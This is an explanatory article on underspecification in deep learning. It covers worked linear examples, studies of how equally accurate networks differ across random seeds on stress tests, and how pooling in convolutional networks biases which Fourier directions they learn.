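# Underspecification in deep learning and neural anisotropy directions

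## What does it mean for a learning problem to be underspecified?

A procedure for training a machine-learning system is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on the standard test but behave differently on other data. This is common in deep learning, where engineers fit networks with very many adjustable numbers to a finite set of examples, and the standard test does not control which of the many good fits training produces. The outcome depends partly on the network's architecture, which is the layout of its layers and connections. Neural anisotropy directions measure that influence by ranking the directions in the input space according to how readily a given architecture separates data along them.

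### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. A deep neural network is a classifier with many layers, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values, a step called random initialisation. A number called the seed determines these values. Training then adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

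Ideally, training would minimise the risk, which is the average loss over everything the data source could produce. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, nobody has access to the full distribution, so training instead minimises the average loss over a finite sample, the training data. To check that a network has not merely memorised this sample, engineers estimate the risk by measuring the loss on held-out data, which are further examples from the same source that were not used to adjust the weights.

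Suppose each input is a point in the plane, with horizontal coordinate x₁ and vertical coordinate x₂, and its label y is +1 or −1. The positive examples cluster near (1, 1) and the negative ones near (−1, −1). A classifier divides the plane into regions with different labels, and its decision boundary is the line or curve where those regions meet. A vertical line through the origin separates the two clusters perfectly, and so do a horizontal line through the origin and the diagonal that passes through it from upper left to lower right.

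The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. It points in the direction where a small step changes the output fastest, which is perpendicular to the boundary when the boundary is straight, as it is here. The gradient is horizontal for the vertical boundary, so moving a point up or down doesn't change the output and the classifier relies only on x₁, while for the horizontal boundary the gradient is vertical and the classifier relies only on x₂.

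An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of these boundaries when all of them fit the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for all the assumptions built into a model, including the choice of architecture. A method needs such a bias to generalise, because a finite sample leaves the label of almost every possible input undetermined.

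### Many predictors with one score

Most later work uses the definition from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). Let the function class F be the set of all functions that the chosen kind of model can represent; for a neural network, these are the functions it can compute with any setting of its weights. A pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. It uses training data to pick one member of F, usually by approximately minimising the loss, and accepts that member if its held-out risk is low. Let F* be the subset of F whose members all have about the same, near-optimal held-out risk. The pipeline is underspecified when it could return many distinct members of F*.

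A system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations is underspecified in the same way. Every point on a line satisfies the single equation u + v = 1, so choosing one solution requires a further rule, such as preferring the solution closest to zero. The analogy is imperfect because two networks with different weights may compute exactly the same function, as when two units in a layer are swapped along with their connections. Such differences are harmless, but underspecification is a problem when members of F* give different outputs on inputs that the held-out data do not cover.

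Whether a pipeline is underspecified therefore depends on what people want from it. In their plain-language account of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. A pipeline for reading retinal photographs, for example, can enforce accuracy on images from familiar cameras but not on images from a new one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information that the task requires. They conclude that more data of the same kind will not necessarily close it.

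### A worked example with two features

If we reduce the two clusters to two points, both features equal the label in every example, so x₁ = y and x₂ = y. A predictor of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, then outputs a·y + (1 − a)·y = y. Every such predictor is exactly right on all training and held-out examples, so all of them belong to F*. But their input gradients are (a, 1 − a), so they range from relying only on x₂ at a = 0 to relying only on x₁ at a = 1.

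At deployment, the second feature reverses, so x₁ = y but x₂ = −y. The output becomes a·y − (1 − a)·y = (2a − 1)·y, which has the right sign when a > 0.5 and the wrong sign when a < 0.5. Predictors with the same perfect held-out score can therefore get every deployment case right or every one wrong, depending on a.

A larger held-out set would not help, since every new example from the same source also has x₁ = x₂ = y. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that near-optimal functions make nearly identical predictions on the source distribution, so they cannot be distinguished by their predictions on samples from it. But one example from outside that distribution, the input (1, −1) with the label +1, rules out every a of 0.5 or less. In the paper's illustration, cows appear on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or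 the background, and the label of a single image of a cow in the desert shows which is correct.

Lee and colleagues also trained a network on a two-dimensional task close to this one, with labelled points in only two opposite quadrants. They gave the network 20 outputs and trained them to fit the labels while disagreeing with each other on unlabelled points from all four quadrants. The outputs learned 20 linear boundaries that together spanned the set consistent with the labels. So gradient-based training can reach these alternatives, at least when the objective rewards disagreement.

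In this small case, one can calculate how training determines a. Write the predictor as w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With squared error, the loss on the training data is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps the value that the random initialisation gave it. Training stops when the sum reaches 1, and the held-out loss is then zero whatever the difference. At deployment the output is (w₁ − w₂)·y, so the predictor will be right about everything if w₁ started out larger than w₂, and wrong about everything if it started out smaller.

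Chance plays a smaller role when the features differ in scale. Suppose x₂ = 3y in training and both weights start at zero. The loss is now (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)², each step moves w₂ three times as far as w₁, and training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The second feature then supplies nine tenths of the output. If it reverses at deployment, the output is 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, which is wrong every time, and small random starting weights would not change that. Here training systematically favors the larger feature, although a predictor that used x₁ alone would have fit the training data just as well.

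Real networks show both effects. D'Amour and Heller report that, in every domain they examined, changing only the random seed changed behaviour that matters in practice. Architecture can also consistently favour some solutions over others, much as the factor of 3 does here.

### When the best predictor must use the misleading feature

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which can also make a model fail at deployment. In a structural failure, the training distribution conflicts with the intended use, so the best predictor on that distribution must rely on a misleading feature.

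Suppose we change the example so that x₁ equals y in a random 90 per cent of training cases, while x₂ equals y in all of them. If we classify by the sign of the output, every predictor with a below 0.5 now scores 100 per cent on held-out data, and every predictor with a above 0.5 scores 90 per cent. The predictors with the top score are exactly those that fail when x₂ reverses. Changing the seed does not solve this problem, so someone has to change the data or the training objective.

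The standard illustration is surgical ink. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with violet ink, so ink in a photograph can help predict the diagnosis in a clinic's own records but be useless elsewhere. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) approved as a medical device in the European market. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. With ink, false alarms rose from 17 to 58, so specificity, the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared, fell from 84.1 per cent to 45.8 per cent. Cropping the photographs to remove the ink raised specificity to 97.2 per cent.

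Those figures establish that the ink changed the network's output, but not why the network came to depend on it. The study suggests only that a predominance of markings in the melanoma training images "may have induced" the association. The numbers would be the same whether the network needed the ink to reach the lowest risk or picked it up by accident while an equally accurate alternative was available. Counting the case as structural requires assuming that ignoring the ink would have reduced accuracy on the training distribution.

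Retraining with new seeds can show that the pipeline was underspecified, but it can't rule that out. If some of the new networks ignore the ink without losing held-out accuracy, the pipeline was underspecified. If they all use it, the failure may be structural, or it may come from an inductive bias that all the networks share, as in the example with x₂ = 3y, where every run failed in the same way although F* contained a better predictor.

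### Rashomon sets, predictive multiplicity and shortcuts

Many models can fit one dataset about equally well, an observation that predates deep learning. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He worried about using such models to explain data. If several models predict equally well but each suggests a different explanation of what produced the data, nobody should trust any single model's explanation.

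The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as every model in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. This is very nearly F*, though definitions differ. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some use error on the training set and others use performance on unseen data. Research on Rashomon sets differs from research on underspecification mostly in its aims. People who study Rashomon sets often want to know how much a variable matters across all the good models, or whether those models include a simple one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) treats a large Rashomon set as good news for that reason. The set also includes every near-optimal function in the class, whether or not a training procedure would find it, whereas underspecification concerns the functions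 the pipeline could return.

Predictive multiplicity is a narrower concept. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) say it occurs when competing models give conflicting predictions for the same training examples. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of examples whose prediction changes under at least one competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share that changes when switching to a single competitor. On the COMPAS dataset of criminal reoffending, they found that one competitor was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best model but disagreed with it on over 17 per cent of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent of people.

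Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerated difference in error. That bound is zero for the predictors a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ because each is perfect on the training data. The example therefore has no predictive multiplicity, even though the predictors disagree completely at deployment. Teney and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that work on Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity looks at data from the training distribution, while underspecification in their sense concerns what happens outside it. However, in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) propose a broader definition of multiplicity that covers any difference in behaviour between equally good models, including differences in robustness on unfamiliar data.

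Work on shortcut learning emphasizes human intentions. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, where the intended rule would have held up. A shortcut may come from underspecification or from a structural fault in the data. Their toy example is a case of underspecification. They trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by using shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by using position. It used position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes moved elsewhere. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional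 network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

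## How differently do equally accurate networks behave?

How much equally accurate networks differ depends on the test. Image classifiers that differ only in their random seed usually score within a percentage point or so of each other on photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings. But copies of one language model with almost the same held-out accuracy differed by 66 points on one simple type of sentence.

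### Retraining the same pipeline

D'Amour and colleagues measured such differences by running a pipeline several times and changing only one arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. They first checked that the resulting networks had nearly equal held-out performance, so that all of them counted as members of F*. They then ran every network on stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure, and compared the spread of those scores with the spread on held-out data. If some networks do well on a stress test and others do badly, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested.

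They also checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, which would mean that some networks were simply better than others, and looked for signs that the differences were systematic rather than sampling noise. The protocol probably understates the problem, since changing the seed reaches only a small part of F*. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that also varying other fairly arbitrary engineering choices, such as the batch size and the optimiser, would reveal a far larger set of equally accurate predictors.

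They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares performance across them, such as a skin-condition classifier's accuracy on each skin type. A shifted test draws its data from a different distribution, such as the usual test photographs with simulated snow. A contrastive test changes a single input in a controlled way and checks how the output responds. For example, a program that rates how similar two sentences are can compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking". If the program doesn't associate the profession with a gender, the two ratings should be equal on average.

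### Image classifiers

For their main vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another large image collection, and fine-tuned each one, which means they trained it further, on ImageNet.

The experiment used two shifted tests. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, and the experiment used the strongest of its five corruption levels. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

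| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images as on clean ones. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its networks varied even more than the ResNets when the contrast changed, so greater scale did not remove the variation. Accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of which networks would perform well under a given corruption.

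The spread on ObjectNet was only about twice the held-out spread for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers calculated how much the scores would vary if the errors fell randomly among the networks. The variation on ObjectNet was larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and lower for BiT), but the variation on the ordinary ImageNet images was not (p = 0.203 and 0.474).

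Networks with similar scores can still disagree about individual images. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet images in the classes that ObjectNet covers, and to 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Pairs of BiT networks disagreed on 9.4 and 25.3 per cent, respectively. Some of the increase from ImageNet to ObjectNet follows from lower accuracy, because two networks that both misclassify an image can choose different wrong labels.

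### Medical images and records

The same group fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initialisation for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth type. The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

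The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. However, the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller test sets give noisier scores. D'Amour and colleagues report that the two spreads differ significantly (p = 0.007), but a test for a difference does not correct for this extra noise. Their comparison of two individual networks is more informative. On the four familiar cameras, the two networks' predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of disease about equally well, but on the fifth camera the match differed visibly between them.

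The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. This extra variation was more than sampling noise would easily explain in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). If the four tests were independent, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

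A clearer case is the prediction of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a record step by step, using three types of recurrent unit and five seeds for each. All 15 scored similarly on held-out data. For the stress test, the researchers changed the time of day attached to each entry and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, since both partly reflect hospital routine rather than the patient's condition. Scores fell and varied more between networks. In two networks that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed many decisions, but the reversals in one network were mostly for different patients or at different times from those in the other.

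In a preliminary follow-up run, a network trained without time stamps had the same held-out performance as before. The best predictor therefore did not need the time of day, so this is a case of underspecification rather than structural failure.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in much simpler models. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude. The researchers also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from clusters of closely correlated gene variants. The predictors performed similarly on British test data but varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and a predictor's performance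 on one group was only weakly related to its performance on the other (rank correlation 0.135).

### Language models

For language, the group used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. They trained five copies of its largest version from scratch on general text, each with a different seed, and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 networks per task. On one task, rating how similar sentences are, the networks' ratings had correlations with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90.

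The researchers then applied the contrastive test with "a woman" and "a man" to many professions. They correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession, according to US labour statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some networks relied on gender stereotypes far more than others. In a second task, networks had to work out which noun a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range about as wide across different types of model. In both tasks, the held-out score was a poor guide to how strongly a network relied on gender. The seed of the original training also affected the gender correlation, especially in the pronoun task, where networks fine-tuned from the same starting copy tended to have similar correlations.

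McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found the most extreme differences, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned a smaller version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which a network must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

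All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out MNLI examples, and any two agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test of syntax in which superficial rules often give the wrong answer. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this one, which swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, and guessing would score 50. On another type of sentence, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

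The networks also made many of the same mistakes. Mean accuracy on the swapped sentences was 19 per cent, so most networks were applying something like the rule that one sentence implies another if they share words. With passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", no network scored above 4 per cent. The seed affected how closely a network followed this rule on some kinds of sentence, but all 100 networks failed on others.

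McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, and that a stronger inductive bias might make the outcome more consistent. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports part of this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the networks that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lie in a different basin from those that failed. A basin is a region of weight settings where the loss is low, separated from other basins by regions of higher loss.

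D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test with their own 100 networks and again found large differences, which held-out MNLI accuracy barely predicted (rank correlation 0.07). MNLI accuracy was a better predictor of accuracy on sentences containing spelling mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.4.

### How much of the spread is noise?

Two equally good networks can get different test scores because each happens to make its mistakes on different examples. To measure how much of the spread between runs has this cause, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small convolutional network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. Mean accuracy was 94.42 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.149 points, though the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

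If the lucky runs had produced better networks, those networks would also have done better on other images from the same source. So Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The networks in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

He also calculated how much spread chance alone would create. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and suppose that a run's errors on different images are independent. The variance of the error rate on n images is then

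(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. A network that is truly better makes fewer errors on many images at once, which adds variance beyond what this formula predicts. Jordan proved that one can estimate the variance in true accuracy by subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1). For CIFAR-10, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, the correction reduces the standard deviation from 0.118 to 0.034 points.

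Retraining a network many times and keeping the one with the best test score is therefore usually a waste of effort. One exception is the large version of BERT, which Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the test scores only from 2.24 points to 2.08, so some of those networks were truly much better than others. For the smaller version, the correction reduced it from 0.80 to 0.21.

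Equally accurate networks can still make different predictions. After long training on CIFAR-10, pairs of Jordan's networks disagreed on 5.19 per cent of the test images, which is close to their error rate. Multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training, with the same seed, produced almost as much disagreement (5.14 per cent). Training amplifies almost any small disturbance, so networks can disagree this much without different seeds.

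Jordan explains why disagreement matches error using earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. The explanation assumes that the runs are calibrated, meaning that among all images that a share q of runs label as positive, a share q really are positive. On these images, a random run is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), and two random runs disagree with the same probability. Calibration also implies that, with two classes, the variance in test scores is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good.

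#### What happens on shifted data

Jordan also applied his correction to the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other test sets. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, a new sample intended to match the original. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. These last three figures are five to eight times larger than the one for the original validation set. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R, but otherwise accuracy on one set was almost unrelated to accuracy on another, and no group of seeds was robust on all of them.

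Jordan considers the cause an open question but says his results fit a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and found that the initial weights affect its behaviour more on inputs unlike any in the training data. The initial weights had a similar hidden influence in the previous section's example with two equally scaled features.

Jordan's results support the central claim of D'Amour and colleagues that networks equally good on held-out data can differ on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues had already tested for chance variation, and their results suggested that the differences on ordinary ImageNet images were mostly noise.

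The largest effects are also too large to be noise of this kind. Since ε(1 − ε) is at most 1/4, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 1/(2√n). This limit is 0.22 percentage points for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, but ResNet-50's standard deviation on the pixelated versions was 2.4 points. The limit would be 5 points even for a test with 100 sentences, but the standard deviation on the swapped sentences in HANS was 17 points. The retinal result is less certain because its test set was small and the researchers did not correct for this.

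ResNet-50 scored about 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the real differences between Jordan's ResNet-18 runs on ObjectNet were a fraction of a point. Almost all of that loss is common to every seed, so it must come from what the runs share, such as the data, the architecture and the training method.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models mostly find that training runs have similar average scores but differ widely on particular tasks. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training progressed very similarly across random seeds, apart from some outlier runs.

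Models with similar task scores can still differ in their underlying predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smallest models. Larger models reconverged faster. The models agreed more on common words and function words than on rare words and content words.

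It is less clear whether benchmark scores are stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the researchers kept the data order fixed and changed only the initialisation, but the ability to predict ordinary text was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three baseline models with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The study tested whether a preliminary training stage helps, and the estimated effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

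The differences can be concentrated in a minority of cases. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested models from three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical construction and training configuration. For each combination, it measured the gap between the best and worst seeds on a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap was 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.160 or more. Where accuracy is well above chance, these values correspond to accuracy gaps of about 1 and 8 percentage points.

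An average over seeds can also describe a model that hardly any seed produces. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested networks trained on addition with longer numbers than those in their training data. The runs fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As the models grew, the average improved gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

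Fine-tuning remains sensitive to the random seed on some tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks, and no seed was best on every task. The variances it reports correspond to standard deviations of up to about 4 points of accuracy. These figures do not include Jordan's correction, so part of the spread may come from the finite test sets.

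In vision, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the concepts that fine-tuned bird classifiers had learned. Two networks that differed only in fine-tuning seed had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks pre-trained by different methods. This suggests that the pre-training method affects what a network learns more than the fine-tuning seed does, though the comparison involves only two seeds.

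Even when overall scores are stable, the choice of seed can change the decision a person receives. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes this point about medicine, where a patient's result may depend on which of several equally accurate models a hospital uses. The expected disagreement between two runs is roughly the error rate, so more accurate models should leave fewer patients with results that depend on the choice of model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that many equally good models can still make largely the same predictions, so their actual disagreement may be far below the theoretical worst case.

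All of these models are small by current commercial standards, but training them repeatedly is still expensive. The main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used one run per configuration because of compute costs.

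## Why do convolutional networks fail on some linearly separable data?

Retraining with new seeds cannot reveal a bias that every run shares. To find out how much of that bias comes from architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, trained several standard convolutional networks (CNNs) on a family of tasks built to be equally easy in principle. Each task can be solved with a single flat boundary, but the CNNs learned only some of them. Much of this failure comes from pooling, in which a network shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values.

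### A family of equally easy tasks

A dataset is linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in more dimensions) divides its classes without error. Each task in the family is a linearly separable distribution called D(v), whose inputs have the form

x = ε·y·v + w.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and v is a unit vector in input space. The noise w is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance σ²(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The noise therefore has standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and zero along v. This makes the component of x along v equal to ε·y, so its sign is always the correct label.

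In two dimensions, with v pointing right, the positive examples lie on the vertical line x₁ = ε and the negative ones on the line x₁ = −ε. Both groups spread vertically with standard deviation σ. The classes are therefore 2ε apart, and σ sets the amount of irrelevant variation. The classes stay separable at any noise level, but more noise makes v harder to find from a finite sample. The main experiment used ε = 1, σ = 3 and images of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the squared length of the signal is 1, while that of the noise averages 9 × 1,023 = 9,207.

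Changing v only rotates the dataset, so a learning method with no preferred directions would score the same for every v. Any systematic difference in accuracy must therefore come from the method.

Ordinary held-out accuracy on D(v) shows whether a network has learned the separating direction v or has only fit accidental patterns in the noise, so no separate stress test is needed. A network that has only fit the noise will do no better than chance on new examples.

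### Training on one wave at a time

Nobody can try every direction, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took v from the two-dimensional Fourier basis. This basis consists of wave patterns that look like regular stripes, each with a whole number of cycles horizontally and vertically. Low frequencies give broad stripes, and the highest frequency alternates from one pixel to the next. Any 32 × 32 greyscale image is a weighted sum of 1,024 such patterns, which are mutually perpendicular as vectors. The usual Fourier transform produces complex numbers, so the researchers combined each frequency with its mirror image to get real-valued cosine and sine patterns. In D(v), the label determines whether one faint set of stripes appears normally or with light and dark reversed.

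For each wave, the researchers generated 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained LeNet (a small early CNN), VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression, which can only learn a flat boundary.

Every CNN except LeNet reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. On the test images, each did well for some waves and badly for others. DenseNet, a very deep network, generalised for only a few. The logistic regression was near-perfect for every wave. Different architectures succeeded on different sets of waves, and accuracy did not simply fall as frequency rose. The main results are for the cosine patterns, and the sine patterns gave similar results.

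The logistic regression succeeds partly because it is less flexible than a deep network. A hyperplane in 1,024 dimensions has practically no chance of fitting 10,000 random labels, so the regression can fit these training images only by using v, whereas a deep network can also fit them without v.

The CNNs could still represent the right answer. Without noise, all of them except LeNet generalised well, and their accuracy fell as the noise level σ increased. In a related experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked directions by ResNet-18's own preference. The network needed more examples for the less favoured directions, but with enough data it generalised perfectly for all of them. The failures therefore depend on which solution training finds when the data are limited and noisy.

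The choice of waves also mattered. When the researchers instead drew v from a random set of perpendicular directions, a network's accuracy was about the same for most of them. A random direction mixes nearly all frequencies, so the effects of favourable and unfavourable frequencies probably average out.

The direction also affected the speed of training. In a separate test with much less noise (σ = 0.5), the networks needed far more training steps to reach a small loss for some waves than for others.

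All these networks trained for 20 passes through the data with the same settings and no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune these settings extensively, and they ask readers to focus on the differences between directions rather than the exact accuracies. A different learning rate or a penalty on large weights might change which waves a network learns, so the results describe each architecture as trained with these settings.

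The data also differ from photographs because one faint linear signal determines the class and every label is correct. LTS4, the research group that published the paper's code, notes in a plain-language account that the findings mostly concern fully separable data with no label noise. How the same bias acts on data that are not perfectly separable is still an open problem.

### Removing the pooling layers

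Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed all the pooling layers and enlarged the fully connected part of each network to handle the resulting larger images. Accuracy became nearly equal across frequencies, and according to LTS4 the networks now generalised for all the Fourier directions.

Test accuracy improved without pooling, even though removing it makes a network more flexible by giving the final layers more inputs. This rules out excess complexity as the reason CNNs overfit here. Excess complexity would also have hurt every direction equally. But removing pooling also changed the size of the final layers, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of pooling.

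Earlier theory had connected pooling with inductive bias. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016) showed that the choice of which positions to pool together affects which parts of an input a network of moderate size can relate to each other in complicated ways. The usual square windows favour relations between nearby pixels, which suits natural images, whereas windows that join each position to its mirror image favour relations between the two halves of a picture. That work concerned positions in the image, while the D(v) experiments found an effect on frequencies.

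Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because all the CNNs tested had pooling, yet they succeeded on very different sets of waves. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) asked whether a network would avoid the effect if it shrank images by striding (computing a convolution only at every second or third position) instead of pooling. Theory gives little reason to expect this, since Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues note in *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) that any stride introduces aliasing, the same mixing of frequencies that pooling causes.

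### How pooling loses information

The simplest case is a linear pooling layer acting on a one-dimensional signal of D values. It works in two steps:

1. It replaces each value with an average of neighbouring values.
2. It keeps every S-th value and discards the rest, which leaves M = D/S values.

Averaging multiplies a wave with ℓ cycles by a factor m[ℓ], without mixing frequencies. This factor is usually smaller for waves with more cycles because their peaks and troughs cancel.

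Discarding values does mix frequencies, an effect called aliasing. On eight positions numbered 0 to 7, take a cosine wave with one cycle and another with three. Both have the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, so if we keep only those positions, we can't tell the two waves apart.

Let x[t] be the strength of frequency t in the input and z[t] its strength in the output. Then

z[t] = (1/√S) · Σ m[t + kM] · x[t + kM],

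where k runs from 0 to S − 1 and the frequencies start again from zero after D − 1. Each output frequency is thus a sum of S input frequencies, spaced M apart. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the corresponding formula for images. If a layer halves both the width and the height, four input frequencies merge into each output frequency.

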